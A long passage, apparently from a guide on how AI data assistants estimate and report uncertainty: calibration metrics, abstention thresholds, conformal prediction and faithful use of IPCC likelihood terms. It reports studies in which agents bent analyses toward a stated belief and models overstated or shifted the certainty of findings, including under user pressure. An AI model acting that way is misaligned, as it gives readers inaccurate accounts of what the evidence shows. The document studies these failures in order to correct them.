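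Miao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stated belief was enough to shift agents' estimates. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing views on immigration and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, 72% of the difference between human researchers with opposing views. A difference of 0.008 remained even when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration was unrelated to the outcome.

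Differences in study design may explain much of the disagreement between Miao and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt, which should produce a smaller difference. Miao and colleagues also had each agent try 100 models and submit one. The two groups' results were nearly the same in the first round, diverged over the next nine, and differed even more when the agents picked a final model. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, which would hide much of the effect of picking one.

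This can happen without any obvious misconduct. In the logs, two agents saw nearly the same negative estimate. The one with anti-immigration views took it as evidence for its position, while the one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Either response would look reasonable in a report. People with advanced statistical training reviewed 40 of the analyses, drawn from all four topics in the study. For 31 of them, most reviewers found no major error, although the reviewers often disagreed with each other.

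An agent can also lean towards an answer when the user has expressed no preference. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) gave agents medical records that were identical except for the exposure's label, which was alcohol, "exposure X" or COVID-19 vaccination. The agents were most likely to conclude that the exposure caused throat cancer when it was labelled alcohol and least likely when it was labelled vaccination. The data contained a real harmful effect, but an agent could make it disappear by controlling for doctor visits that happened after the exposure. Similar differences appeared with election results and military forecasts.

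An analyst can reasonably use prior knowledge, because a surprising claim should need stronger evidence. But someone who asks what a dataset shows may not want the model's prior knowledge to affect the answer. A builder can test for this influence by rerunning the analysis with neutral labels and comparing the results. The neutral version shouldn't automatically replace the original, since the original labels also carry information the analysis needs, such as which measurements came after the exposure.

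### Reporting the choices

When the choices are few, an assistant can run all of them and report the range next to the usual margin of error. For the river, it could write: "The water warmed by 0.15 °C per decade, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.35 °C. Eleven other reasonable analyses gave trends between −0.04 and 0.33 °C per decade." A reader can then see the error within one analysis (the interval) and the effect of the choices (the range) without knowing how to combine them. The assistant should also keep a list of every analysis it ran, including those it didn't report. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts as well, which would reveal any instruction to look for a particular result.

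The question about 2025 involves few enough analytic choices to list. The main ones are which datasets to include and whether to rank the years in each dataset or average the datasets first. Ranking and averaging can give different answers. If 2025 were 0.01 °C cooler than 2023 in six datasets and 0.05 °C warmer in two, most datasets would rank 2025 as cooler, but the average would make it 0.005 °C warmer. An honest answer would report how WMO's eight datasets split on which year was warmer and whether averaging them first gives the same order.

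## Estimating the chance that the system's answer is wrong

All the margins and ranges so far assume that the system ran the right analysis. The 95% interval for the lake's temperature, for example, accounts only for uncertainty in the readings, but readers can easily think the 95% also accounts for the chance that the system ran the wrong analysis.

Suppose that a system runs the right analysis 85% of the time, and that 95% of the intervals from right analyses contain the true value. If w is the share of intervals from wrong analyses that contain it, the overall interval hit rate is

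0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × w

If intervals from wrong analyses almost never contain the true value, w is close to zero and the hit rate is only about 81%. A w this low is realistic for large errors, such as reporting emissions of 750 tonnes when the total is 350. If one in five wrong analyses gives an interval that contains the true value by luck, the hit rate is 84%. Widening the intervals from 95% to 99% would raise the 81% rate only to 84%, while making the system right 95% of the time would raise it to 90%.

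A wrong analysis is more likely to give the right answer by luck when there are only two possible answers. In Berkeley Earth's data, there is a 92% chance that 2023 was warmer than 2025. If the system analyzes the data correctly 85% of the time, and a wrong analysis picks the warmer year half the time, its answer has about an 86% chance of being correct (0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.5).

The 85% is an average over many questions. A simple lookup may almost always work, while a query that joins six tables may fail half the time. Developers therefore try to give each answer its own confidence score.

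### How to judge a confidence score

According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of such systems, researchers usually judge a confidence score on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and how well it is calibrated. A score can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that an assistant gives ten answers, six of them right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Squared errors |
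|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 2 × 0.3² + 1 × 0.7² = 0.67 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 × 0.5² = 0.50 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)² = (0.85 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 10 ≈ 0.20

Lower is better. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

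ECE = 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.3 × |0.67 − 0.70| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.50| ≈ 0.16

If the assistant had stated 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, but those percentages would not help a reader decide which answers to check. The Brier score would penalise this by rising to 0.24. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given a higher percentage than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It does not depend on calibration. The ten answers in the table have an AUROC of 0.79, while a constant 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

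Small samples inflate ECE. If a system gives five answers at 90% confidence, their accuracy can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated system would show a gap of at least ten percentage points in that group.

### Asking the model and reading its probabilities

There are four main ways to get a confidence score:

| Method | How it works | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The model states a probability, or judges its finished answer | None, or one call |
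| Token probabilities | A program combines the probabilities of the pieces of text in the query | None, if the provider exposes them |
| Agreement | The model answers several times, and the score is the share of runs that give the most common result | Several calls |
| Separate checker | Another model, or a small trained classifier, examines the answer | One call, or labelled examples |

Asking the model how confident it is is the easiest method to set up, but the scores are often far too high. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, asked five models about 2,000 questions on Wikipedia tables. Their average stated confidence ranged from 89% to 99.5%, but only 66% to 76% of their answers were right. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but it gave nearly all its answers very high confidence, so its scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones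 (AUROC 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). On a harder set of questions, a follow-up call asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether its answers were correct, and its judgements were slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.42). These are older models, and results for a newer one appear below.

A builder can correct overconfidence by comparing past scores with past results and adjusting new scores to match. For Llama 3.3, standard corrections of this kind reduced Voss's calibration error from 0.32 to below 0.05, but left the AUROC at 0.52 because they lowered the scores without changing their order. The corrected score would be close to 69%, the model's accuracy, for nearly every question, so it would be accurate on average but wouldn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

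Token probabilities contain more information. A model writes a query in short pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability. If a query has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, the average is 0.98 but the product is only 0.45, so the score depends heavily on how the program combines them. Many tokens also hardly matter, such as spaces and optional keywords. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, got better results by concentrating on table names, column names, joins and filters. These are their results for GPT-4o-mini on the BIRD benchmark:

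| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| The model's judgement of its own query | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average probability, all tokens | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Agreement between query results | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Average probability, important tokens only | 0.83 | 0.10 |

Correcting the scores against past results helps here too. In *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a standard correction made raw token probabilities much better calibrated. Calibration and error detection both improved when they also used how often each part of the SQL query recurred in the model's alternative queries.

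But token probabilities can also become poor indicators of error when developers train a model for a narrow task. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose the tables and columns for a query, and its probabilities clustered near 1 whether the choice was right or wrong.

### Agreement and separate checkers

Repeated runs needn't use the same input. Voss presented each table in four formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV) and counted how many of the four answers matched. More than 85% of the answers were right when all four agreed, compared with less than 40% when fewer than three did. On the harder questions, the agreement methods had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, compared with 0.42 to 0.77 for stated confidence and self-judgement. The agreement methods needed four or five calls per question instead of one or two.

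A separate checker can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. When GPT-4o reviewed queries in the tests described earlier, it caught 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 31% of the right ones. If a checker with those rates reviewed 100 answers from a system that is right 85% of the time, it would pass about 61, of which about two would be wrong. It would also block about 26 right answers. The benefit in practice is probably smaller, because the errors that remain in a good system tend to be harder to spot than the errors in a benchmark.

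### Confidence over a whole run

Most of these tests scored a single query or answer. An agent that searches for data, writes code and revises it has more chances to fail. If it takes four steps, each right 96% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole run is right about 85% of the time (0.96⁴).

Errors in different steps are often linked, and multiplying the steps' chances of success then gives the wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. Suppose two steps both succeed if a single toss lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance, so multiplying gives 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the run never succeeds. Perfectly calibrated confidence in each step therefore isn't enough to calculate confidence in the result.

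They also asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. On 300 questions that required searching for documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 72% of the time but was overconfident at every step. Its stated probability was about 25 percentage points too high early in a run and about 61 points too high late in a run, though the late figure is based on only 13 observations.

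On simulated household tasks with up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues compared the agents' stated confidence with a formula based only on the number of steps taken. The formula had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for stated confidence. The step count worked well because failing runs tended to continue until the step limit. On the search questions, where most runs were about equally short, the step count was no better than guessing, and Gemini's stated confidence ranked the runs better. Builders should therefore check whether a confidence score beats a simple baseline such as run length.

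In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared several kinds of score on complete runs by five models. The four sets of tasks involved using software tools, including customer service for an airline and a telecoms company.

| Score | Extra work per task | Average best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model's judgement of its own run | One call | 0.69 |
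| Agreement on the actions taken | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three more runs and a small comparison model | 0.60 |
| Another model's judgement of whether the runs reached the same outcome | Three more runs and three calls | 0.69 |

These averages overstate the performance a builder could expect, because they use the best version of each method for each model and set of tasks, which a builder wouldn't know in advance. For one model on the telecoms tasks, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the run but 0.23 when taken only from the first step. No method worked reliably everywhere, and none of the tasks involved analysing scientific data, so a builder would have to repeat the comparison on the kinds of questions the assistant will answer.

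### Answering only above a threshold

An assistant can decline to answer, or pass the question to a person, when its confidence score is below a threshold. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) tests this using a score that combined several signals and a model that got 45% of questions right. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Share of answers wrong | Right answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
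|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% | 450 | 550 |
| Set for at most 40% wrong | 58% | 38% | 360 | 220 |
| Set for at most 30% wrong | 27% | 24% | 205 | 65 |

The lower threshold is worthwhile because it avoids 330 wrong answers and gives up 90 right ones. Raising it further avoids another 155 wrong answers but gives up another 155 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A hospital choosing a dose might accept losing those right answers, but someone exploring a dataset for ideas probably wouldn't. Agreement between repeated answers, used alone, couldn't meet either target at any threshold.

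Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues built a threshold into an agent that summarises biomedical databases, some with more than 2,000 tables. In *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), the agent attempts each task five times. If it uses a table in all five attempts or in none, that table adds no uncertainty. If it uses the table in a share p of the attempts, the uncertainty is

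H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

For a table used in three of the five attempts, H is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. The program averages H over the tables and adds a measure based on token probabilities and on whether the five summaries agree. If the sum is above a threshold, the agent declines to answer.

The finished agent averaged 8.4 correct claims per summary on a private database and 9.9 on public cancer data, compared with 3.0 and 3.6 for a standard SQL agent. The improvement can't be attributed to abstention alone, because Stoisser and colleagues also trained their agent with rewards for working code, broad coverage of the data and confident summaries. They tested it on only 20 tasks per database and used a language model to judge which claims were correct.

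### Conformal prediction

A threshold that worked on past questions may let through more errors on new ones. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that choose the threshold in a way that guarantees an error rate, under certain assumptions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, use a version that works as follows:

1. The builder collects n past questions with known correct answers and runs the assistant on all of them.
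2. For each possible threshold, a program counts W, the number of wrong answers with a score at or above it.
3. The program picks the lowest threshold for which (W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the error rate the builder will accept.
4. The assistant answers a new question only if its score reaches that threshold.

With 199 past questions and α = 10%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong answers, since (19 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 10%. Adding one to W and n allows for the new question, whose answer might also be wrong. For α = 1%, the builder needs at least 99 past questions, even if the assistant gets none of them wrong.

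The method works with any confidence score, but with a bad one the assistant declines more often. The guarantee limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, and a declined question counts as no error. In the middle row of the table above, 22% of all questions got a wrong answer, but 38% of the answers given were wrong, and the second figure is what matters to someone reading an answer. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* also tries to guarantee a limit on the share of answers that are wrong. For the 40% target, the model answered only 16% of questions with the guaranteed threshold, compared with 58% without the guarantee.

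The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. An assistant could meet a 10% error limit while getting 2% of simple lookups and 30% of complicated joins wrong.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new question comes from the same source as the past ones, and any of the past ones could equally well have been the new one. A new database breaks this assumption. Suppose a builder sets the threshold on a climate database with clear column names, where 80% agreement between runs usually means the answer is right. In a hospital database with coded columns, the model might misread the same code in most runs. The runs would still show 80% agreement, but far more of the answers would be wrong. A new model version or a different group of users can cause the same problem. In each case, the builder needs new questions with known answers.

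Liu and colleagues set thresholds for four text-to-SQL models on nine databases and applied them to ten others. With a 10% limit, the average error rate was between 9% and 11%, so it stayed close to the limit even without the guarantee. However, all 19 databases came from the same benchmark, and a real organisation's database could differ from them much more than they differ from each other.

The labels mattered more. As in most such work, an answer counted as correct if it matched the result of the reference query on one database. Two SQL experts judged the answers of two of the models without seeing the reference queries. By their judgement, thresholds with a nominal 10% limit on wrong answers let them through on 20.0% and 17.2% of the questions. The mathematics was correct, but the guarantee covered only agreement with the reference query's result, which a wrong query can match by coincidence.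 The reference queries also had errors in an estimated 17.5% of the questions.

A guarantee may also cover only part of the work. Chen and colleagues use conformal prediction to detect mistakes in choosing tables and columns, so that a person can correct them. But in their test on BIRD, a model that received exactly the right tables and columns wrote the correct query only 72% of the time.

### When every run makes the same assumption

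Repeated runs by the same model aren't independent. If they were, and each had a 20% chance of being wrong, five runs would all be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Suppose instead that a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in every run, gives varying answers on 20, and makes the same wrong assumption in every run on the other ten. Its five runs would agree on at least 80 questions, and the agreed answer would be wrong on ten of them. Running it 50 times instead of five wouldn't reduce those ten errors.

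An unstated assumption tends to produce this kind of error because the model applies it without checking alternatives. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) gives the example "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" "Over 18" could refer to the patient's age now or at diagnosis. If the model always uses current age, every run returns the same number, and the agreement score is 100% even if the user meant age at diagnosis. Reformatting the table wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the assumption comes from the question.

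One method has the model write out several readings of the question, then several queries for each reading. If the readings differ, the system should ask the user. If the answers vary within a single reading, the model is unstable and a person should review the query. Identical answers to clearly different readings are also a warning sign, because the model may be ignoring the distinction. In a clinical test, the quarter of questions with high scores for both ambiguity and instability contained 51% of the errors, so reviewing only those questions would miss about half the errors. The method also can't help with a reading that the model never lists.

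Changing the data, as in the earlier racing example, can expose other shared mistakes. Liu and colleagues had each model write 50 queries per question and grouped the queries by result, first on one database and then on many altered copies of it. When the experts judged the answers, grouping by results on the altered copies raised the AUROC by 7.0 points for one model and 1.5 for the other, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The altered copies only separate queries that differ from each other, so if all 50 contain the same mistake, they agree on every copy.

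Testing the score on past questions helps when the answers are unanimous but wrong, because each such case counts as an error and lowers the confidence assigned to unanimous answers. The test misses these errors if the person who wrote the reference answers made the same assumption as the model.

For the 2025 question, an assistant that can query only ERA5 would answer "third" in all 50 runs, so its agreement score would be 100%. A single query to NASA's GISTEMP would give better evidence of whether that answer is wrong than another 50 runs would.

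## Keeping the confidence and scope stated by the source

Sometimes the source has already stated the uncertainty, so the assistant doesn't have to estimate it. WMO ranks 2025 as the "second or third" warmest year, and the assistant only has to repeat this. But if it condenses the report into one sentence, it may write "third". It can also make a finding sound more certain, by turning "may cause" into "causes", or extend it to people, places or periods the source didn't cover.

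### The IPCC's two scales

The best-known system for stating uncertainty in words comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its reports use calibrated language, a fixed set of terms with defined meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales. The IPCC used the same guidance for its sixth and latest assessment, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a history of these methods. The seventh is still in preparation (IPCC, 2026).

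The first scale is confidence. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level from "very low" to "very high". They don't use a formula, and the level isn't a probability. For example, the IPCC has "high confidence" that peak winds in the most intense tropical cyclones will increase as the planet warms, according to Inside Climate News' *Six Takeaways About Tropical Cyclones and Hurricanes From The New IPCC Report*.

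The second scale is likelihood, which does express a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The guidance allows the terms with an asterisk only where appropriate. The ranges overlap, so "likely" doesn't rule out a probability of 95%.

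The IPCC considers it "likely" that major storms have become a larger share of the world's tropical cyclones over four decades. The first version of that sentence also applied "likely" to a second claim, that storms in the western North Pacific now peak farther north. The IPCC's *Errata* (2021) changed the term for the second claim to "very likely". An assistant with an early copy of the report would therefore give the wrong term for that claim even if it copied the sentence exactly.

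A missing term can carry information. IPCC authors may omit the confidence level from a likelihood statement if it is high or very high, and they may state a finding as fact if the evidence is overwhelming. A model that adds "may" to such a fact distorts it. Replacing a word with a synonym is also risky, because governments approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. At the 2021 session, delegates argued over "unequivocally" and over whether to write "main" or "dominant".

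An assistant can use the likelihood scale for its own results, but it has to say so. Berkeley Earth's data give a 92% chance that 2023 was warmer than 2025, which would count as "very likely". But under the guidance, a likelihood term should rest on high confidence, and the datasets rank the two years differently. The assistant should therefore limit the statement to Berkeley Earth's data and not present it as an IPCC finding.

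### How readers interpret the terms

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people in 24 countries interpret the IPCC's terms for probability. When a sentence described more frequent heatwaves and heavy rain as "very likely", most participants took this to mean a probability of around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. The IPCC means at least 90%. Participants generally underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. In an earlier American experiment, interpretations also varied with participants' ideology.

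Adding the numbers helped. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of the roughly 10,000 participants interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they also saw the probabilities. For the most extreme terms, the numbers doubled the share of correct interpretations. An assistant should therefore keep the IPCC's term and print its range next to it, even though many readers will still misjudge it. (The next section discusses the choice between words and numbers in general.)

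Although readers understate high probabilities, a model that changes "likely" to "very likely" would give the wrong probability to anyone who knows the scale. Printing the probability range that "likely" stands for helps readers without changing the finding.

For low probabilities, the IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" over positive ones such as "a small probability". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In their survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, some of the IPCC's wording made people think that scientists were divided or that predictions were implausible, according to the news article *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025). An assistant can stay faithful to the source and still include positive wording by keeping "unlikely"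 and adding "a probability of up to 33%".

### Guessing a confidence level

Early tests measured whether models knew how confident scientists were in their findings. For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment that ended with a confidence level in brackets. They removed the level from 300 of them and asked three models to guess whether it was low, medium, high or very high. GPT-4 guessed 47% of the levels correctly after seeing four examples, while three people without climate expertise averaged 36%. All three models overestimated the confidence of statements labeled low or medium.

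The models weren't necessarily overconfident in general. A model that can't tell the levels apart will give similar ratings to everything, rating the low ones too high and the high ones too low. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rating was slightly below the correct average. Only Cohere's Command-XL was clearly overconfident overall, by about 0.7 of a level.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The best of these models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 48.7% right. A much smaller classifier that the researchers trained on the other ClimateX sentences got 53.7%.

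They also varied how much reasoning text Gemini 2.5 Flash could write before answering. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with a limit of 768 tokens, and 41.7% at the maximum. Each figure has a 95% margin of error of about ±5.6 percentage points, so the early gain could be due to chance. The model's average rating rose from 6% too high with no reasoning to 21% too high with a limit of 384 tokens. Longer reasoning didn't help this model, though newer ones may behave differently.

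When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, its accuracy jumped to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the IPCC's reports are online, so the model may have found the original sentence with its label attached and copied the label instead of judging the evidence.

When a data assistant repeats a sentence from an IPCC report, it should keep the sentence's confidence level and should not invent one if the sentence has none. A score of 47% at guessing removed confidence labels is poor evidence of how often a model would drop or change a label it can see, because guessing tests what the model knows about climate research rather than whether it reproduces a text faithfully.

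### When the label is in view

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) asked 19 small open models to choose the confidence level for each of 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, which uses a similar scale. Some prompts contained only the claim. Others added a description of the evidence, then the research gaps, and finally the passage in which the assessment's authors explain their confidence.

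In some conditions, the user also pushed for a wrong answer, for example by saying that several researchers considered the evidence weak. The table shows how often four of the models still chose the correct level after such an appeal to authority:

| Model | Claim only | Evidence added | Research gaps added | Confidence passage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 38% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 27% | 29% | 57% |
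| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 24% | 19% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27% | 17% | 12% | 47% |

All four models scored highest with the confidence passage, but each still chose the wrong level for at least 41% of the claims. For Llama and Gemma, adding the research gaps lowered scores unless the confidence passage was also included. An assistant that retrieves a report's list of uncertainties should therefore retrieve its confidence statement too.

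The test may exaggerate how easily pressure changes models' answers, because the user's message also told them to "rate it accordingly", and some models may have just followed that instruction. Pressure may also affect larger models less. The scores without pressure also need careful interpretation, because Mistral-7B got 52.9% right from the claim alone, while always answering "high" would have got 53.9%.

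Services that answer climate questions have used the IPCC's text for several years. ChatClimate, an early system from 2023, gave a chatbot passages from IPCC reports to base its answers on. In the same year, Bulian and colleagues had people rate models' three- or four-paragraph answers to climate questions. The raters judged whether each answer was accurate, complete and specific, and whether it conveyed uncertainty properly.

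More recently, *CLINB* (2025), a benchmark of climate answers, instructs models to cite their sources, including the source of every image. *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026) describes Fuxi-Climate, a language model whose training data include complete IPCC reports, and scores models on how well they acknowledge uncertainty. Neither approach guarantees that an answer keeps the source's confidence or likelihood terms. An answer can cite the right page and include a paragraph about uncertainty but still use "will" where the IPCC wrote "likely".

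### Summaries that widen a finding

Most research papers have no official scale, so their limits are in the ordinary wording. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. Peters and Chin-Yee classified a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

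- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "statins reduce heart attacks";
- used the present tense;
- recommended an action.

A summary overgeneralised if it contained such a conclusion and the original didn't. The models received one of three requests. One simply asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. For 100 medical abstracts, these were the numbers of overgeneralised summaries:

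| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, so the highest possible number was 80. Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Across all the models, it raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "about twice as likely", but odds aren't probabilities. For ChatGPT-4o, the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion rose from 48 to 61. They suggest the instruction may have backfired, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they didn't test this.

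They also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The gap might be smaller for press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

The measure counts some very mild changes as overgeneralisation. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries always equals the number that switched from the past to the present tense. In one case, the original abstract said that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and the summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them, a change many readers would accept.

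One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary omitted the dose, the period and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the original conclusion.

### Tests with newer models

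The closest test of newer models measures certainty, not scope. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite scientific findings as newspaper sentences and paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. The table shows how often three of the larger models changed the certainty:

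| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology: raised | Radiology: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three models changed the certainty of many sentences, sometimes lowering it. In the news task, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. The individual judgements are noisy because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. However, GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical participant did.

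Belem and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt one at a time, and averaged the results over five smaller models. An instruction against unsupported content, though similar to Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy, slightly reduced the share of paraphrases with raised certainty, from 25.8% to 24.6%. An explicit instruction to preserve certainty reduced it further, to 19.4%. Even with all the instructions, about 40% of the paraphrases raised or lowered the certainty.

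The two studies conflict on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero, because this reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero increased changes in certainty by 9–20%. The studies tested different models and measured different things, so a builder should try both zero and a higher temperature on the assistant's own sources.

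Repeated paraphrasing can increase overstatement. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences once, it made 20% of them sound more certain. After it had paraphrased its own output five times, 40% sounded more certain than the original. If an assistant passes text through several models, each one should receive the source's sentence, not only the previous model's summary.

Some sources may have lost their hedges before an assistant reads them. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. The drop is consistent with researchers using models to edit their writing, but it doesn't prove that the models caused the change, and other fields may differ.

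### How people and models read general statements

"Statins reduce heart attacks" is a generic, a statement about a whole category that doesn't specify how many members it applies to. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees interpret generics. Each person read 18 research conclusions, some written as generics, some in the past tense, and some with "might" or "the study suggests". They rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was, both on five-point scales. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 runs each.

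On average, participants rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, so tense had a small effect on how people understood a finding. But they rated past-tense conclusions very slightly more credible than generics.

Psychologists and biomedical researchers thought the generics applied less widely than laypeople did, rating them 0.32 and 0.48 points lower, respectively. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did. A researcher who writes "statins reduce heart attacks" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands.

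When asked how to report a significant result with a medium effect, 64% of human participants chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Only 6% chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of runs, often because it sounded clear and confident, while DeepSeek mostly agreed with the humans. ChatGPT-5's preference might help explain why models write so many generics, but choosing a sentence in a survey is a different task from summarising a paper.

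### One finding in two summaries

The IPCC's corrected finding about tropical cyclones has three parts:

- It is likely that major storms (Category 3–5) have become a larger share of tropical cyclones worldwide over four decades.
- It is very likely that storms in the western North Pacific now reach their peak farther north.
- The IPCC has medium confidence that natural variability alone can't explain these changes.

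A summary that said "Climate change is making hurricanes stronger and pushing them north" would distort the source. It omits all three hedges and applies a shift in one ocean region to every hurricane. It also treats a rise in the share of storms that are major as a claim about hurricanes in general. Finally, it gives climate change as the cause, when the IPCC concluded only, with medium confidence, that natural variability could not be the sole explanation.

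A faithful summary is longer: "According to the IPCC's 2021 report, major storms have likely (66–100% probability) become a larger share of the world's tropical cyclones over four decades. Storms in the western North Pacific very likely (90–100%) peak farther north than before. The IPCC has medium confidence that natural variability alone can't explain these changes." If there is room for only one sentence, the assistant should report one finding with its hedge rather than all three without hedges.

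As with figures, the program should store the label separately and print it itself:

```
finding:     major storms are a larger share of tropical cyclones
scope:       worldwide, last four decades
likelihood:  likely (66–100%)
source:      IPCC, 2021, finding A.3.4, corrected 21 October 2021
```

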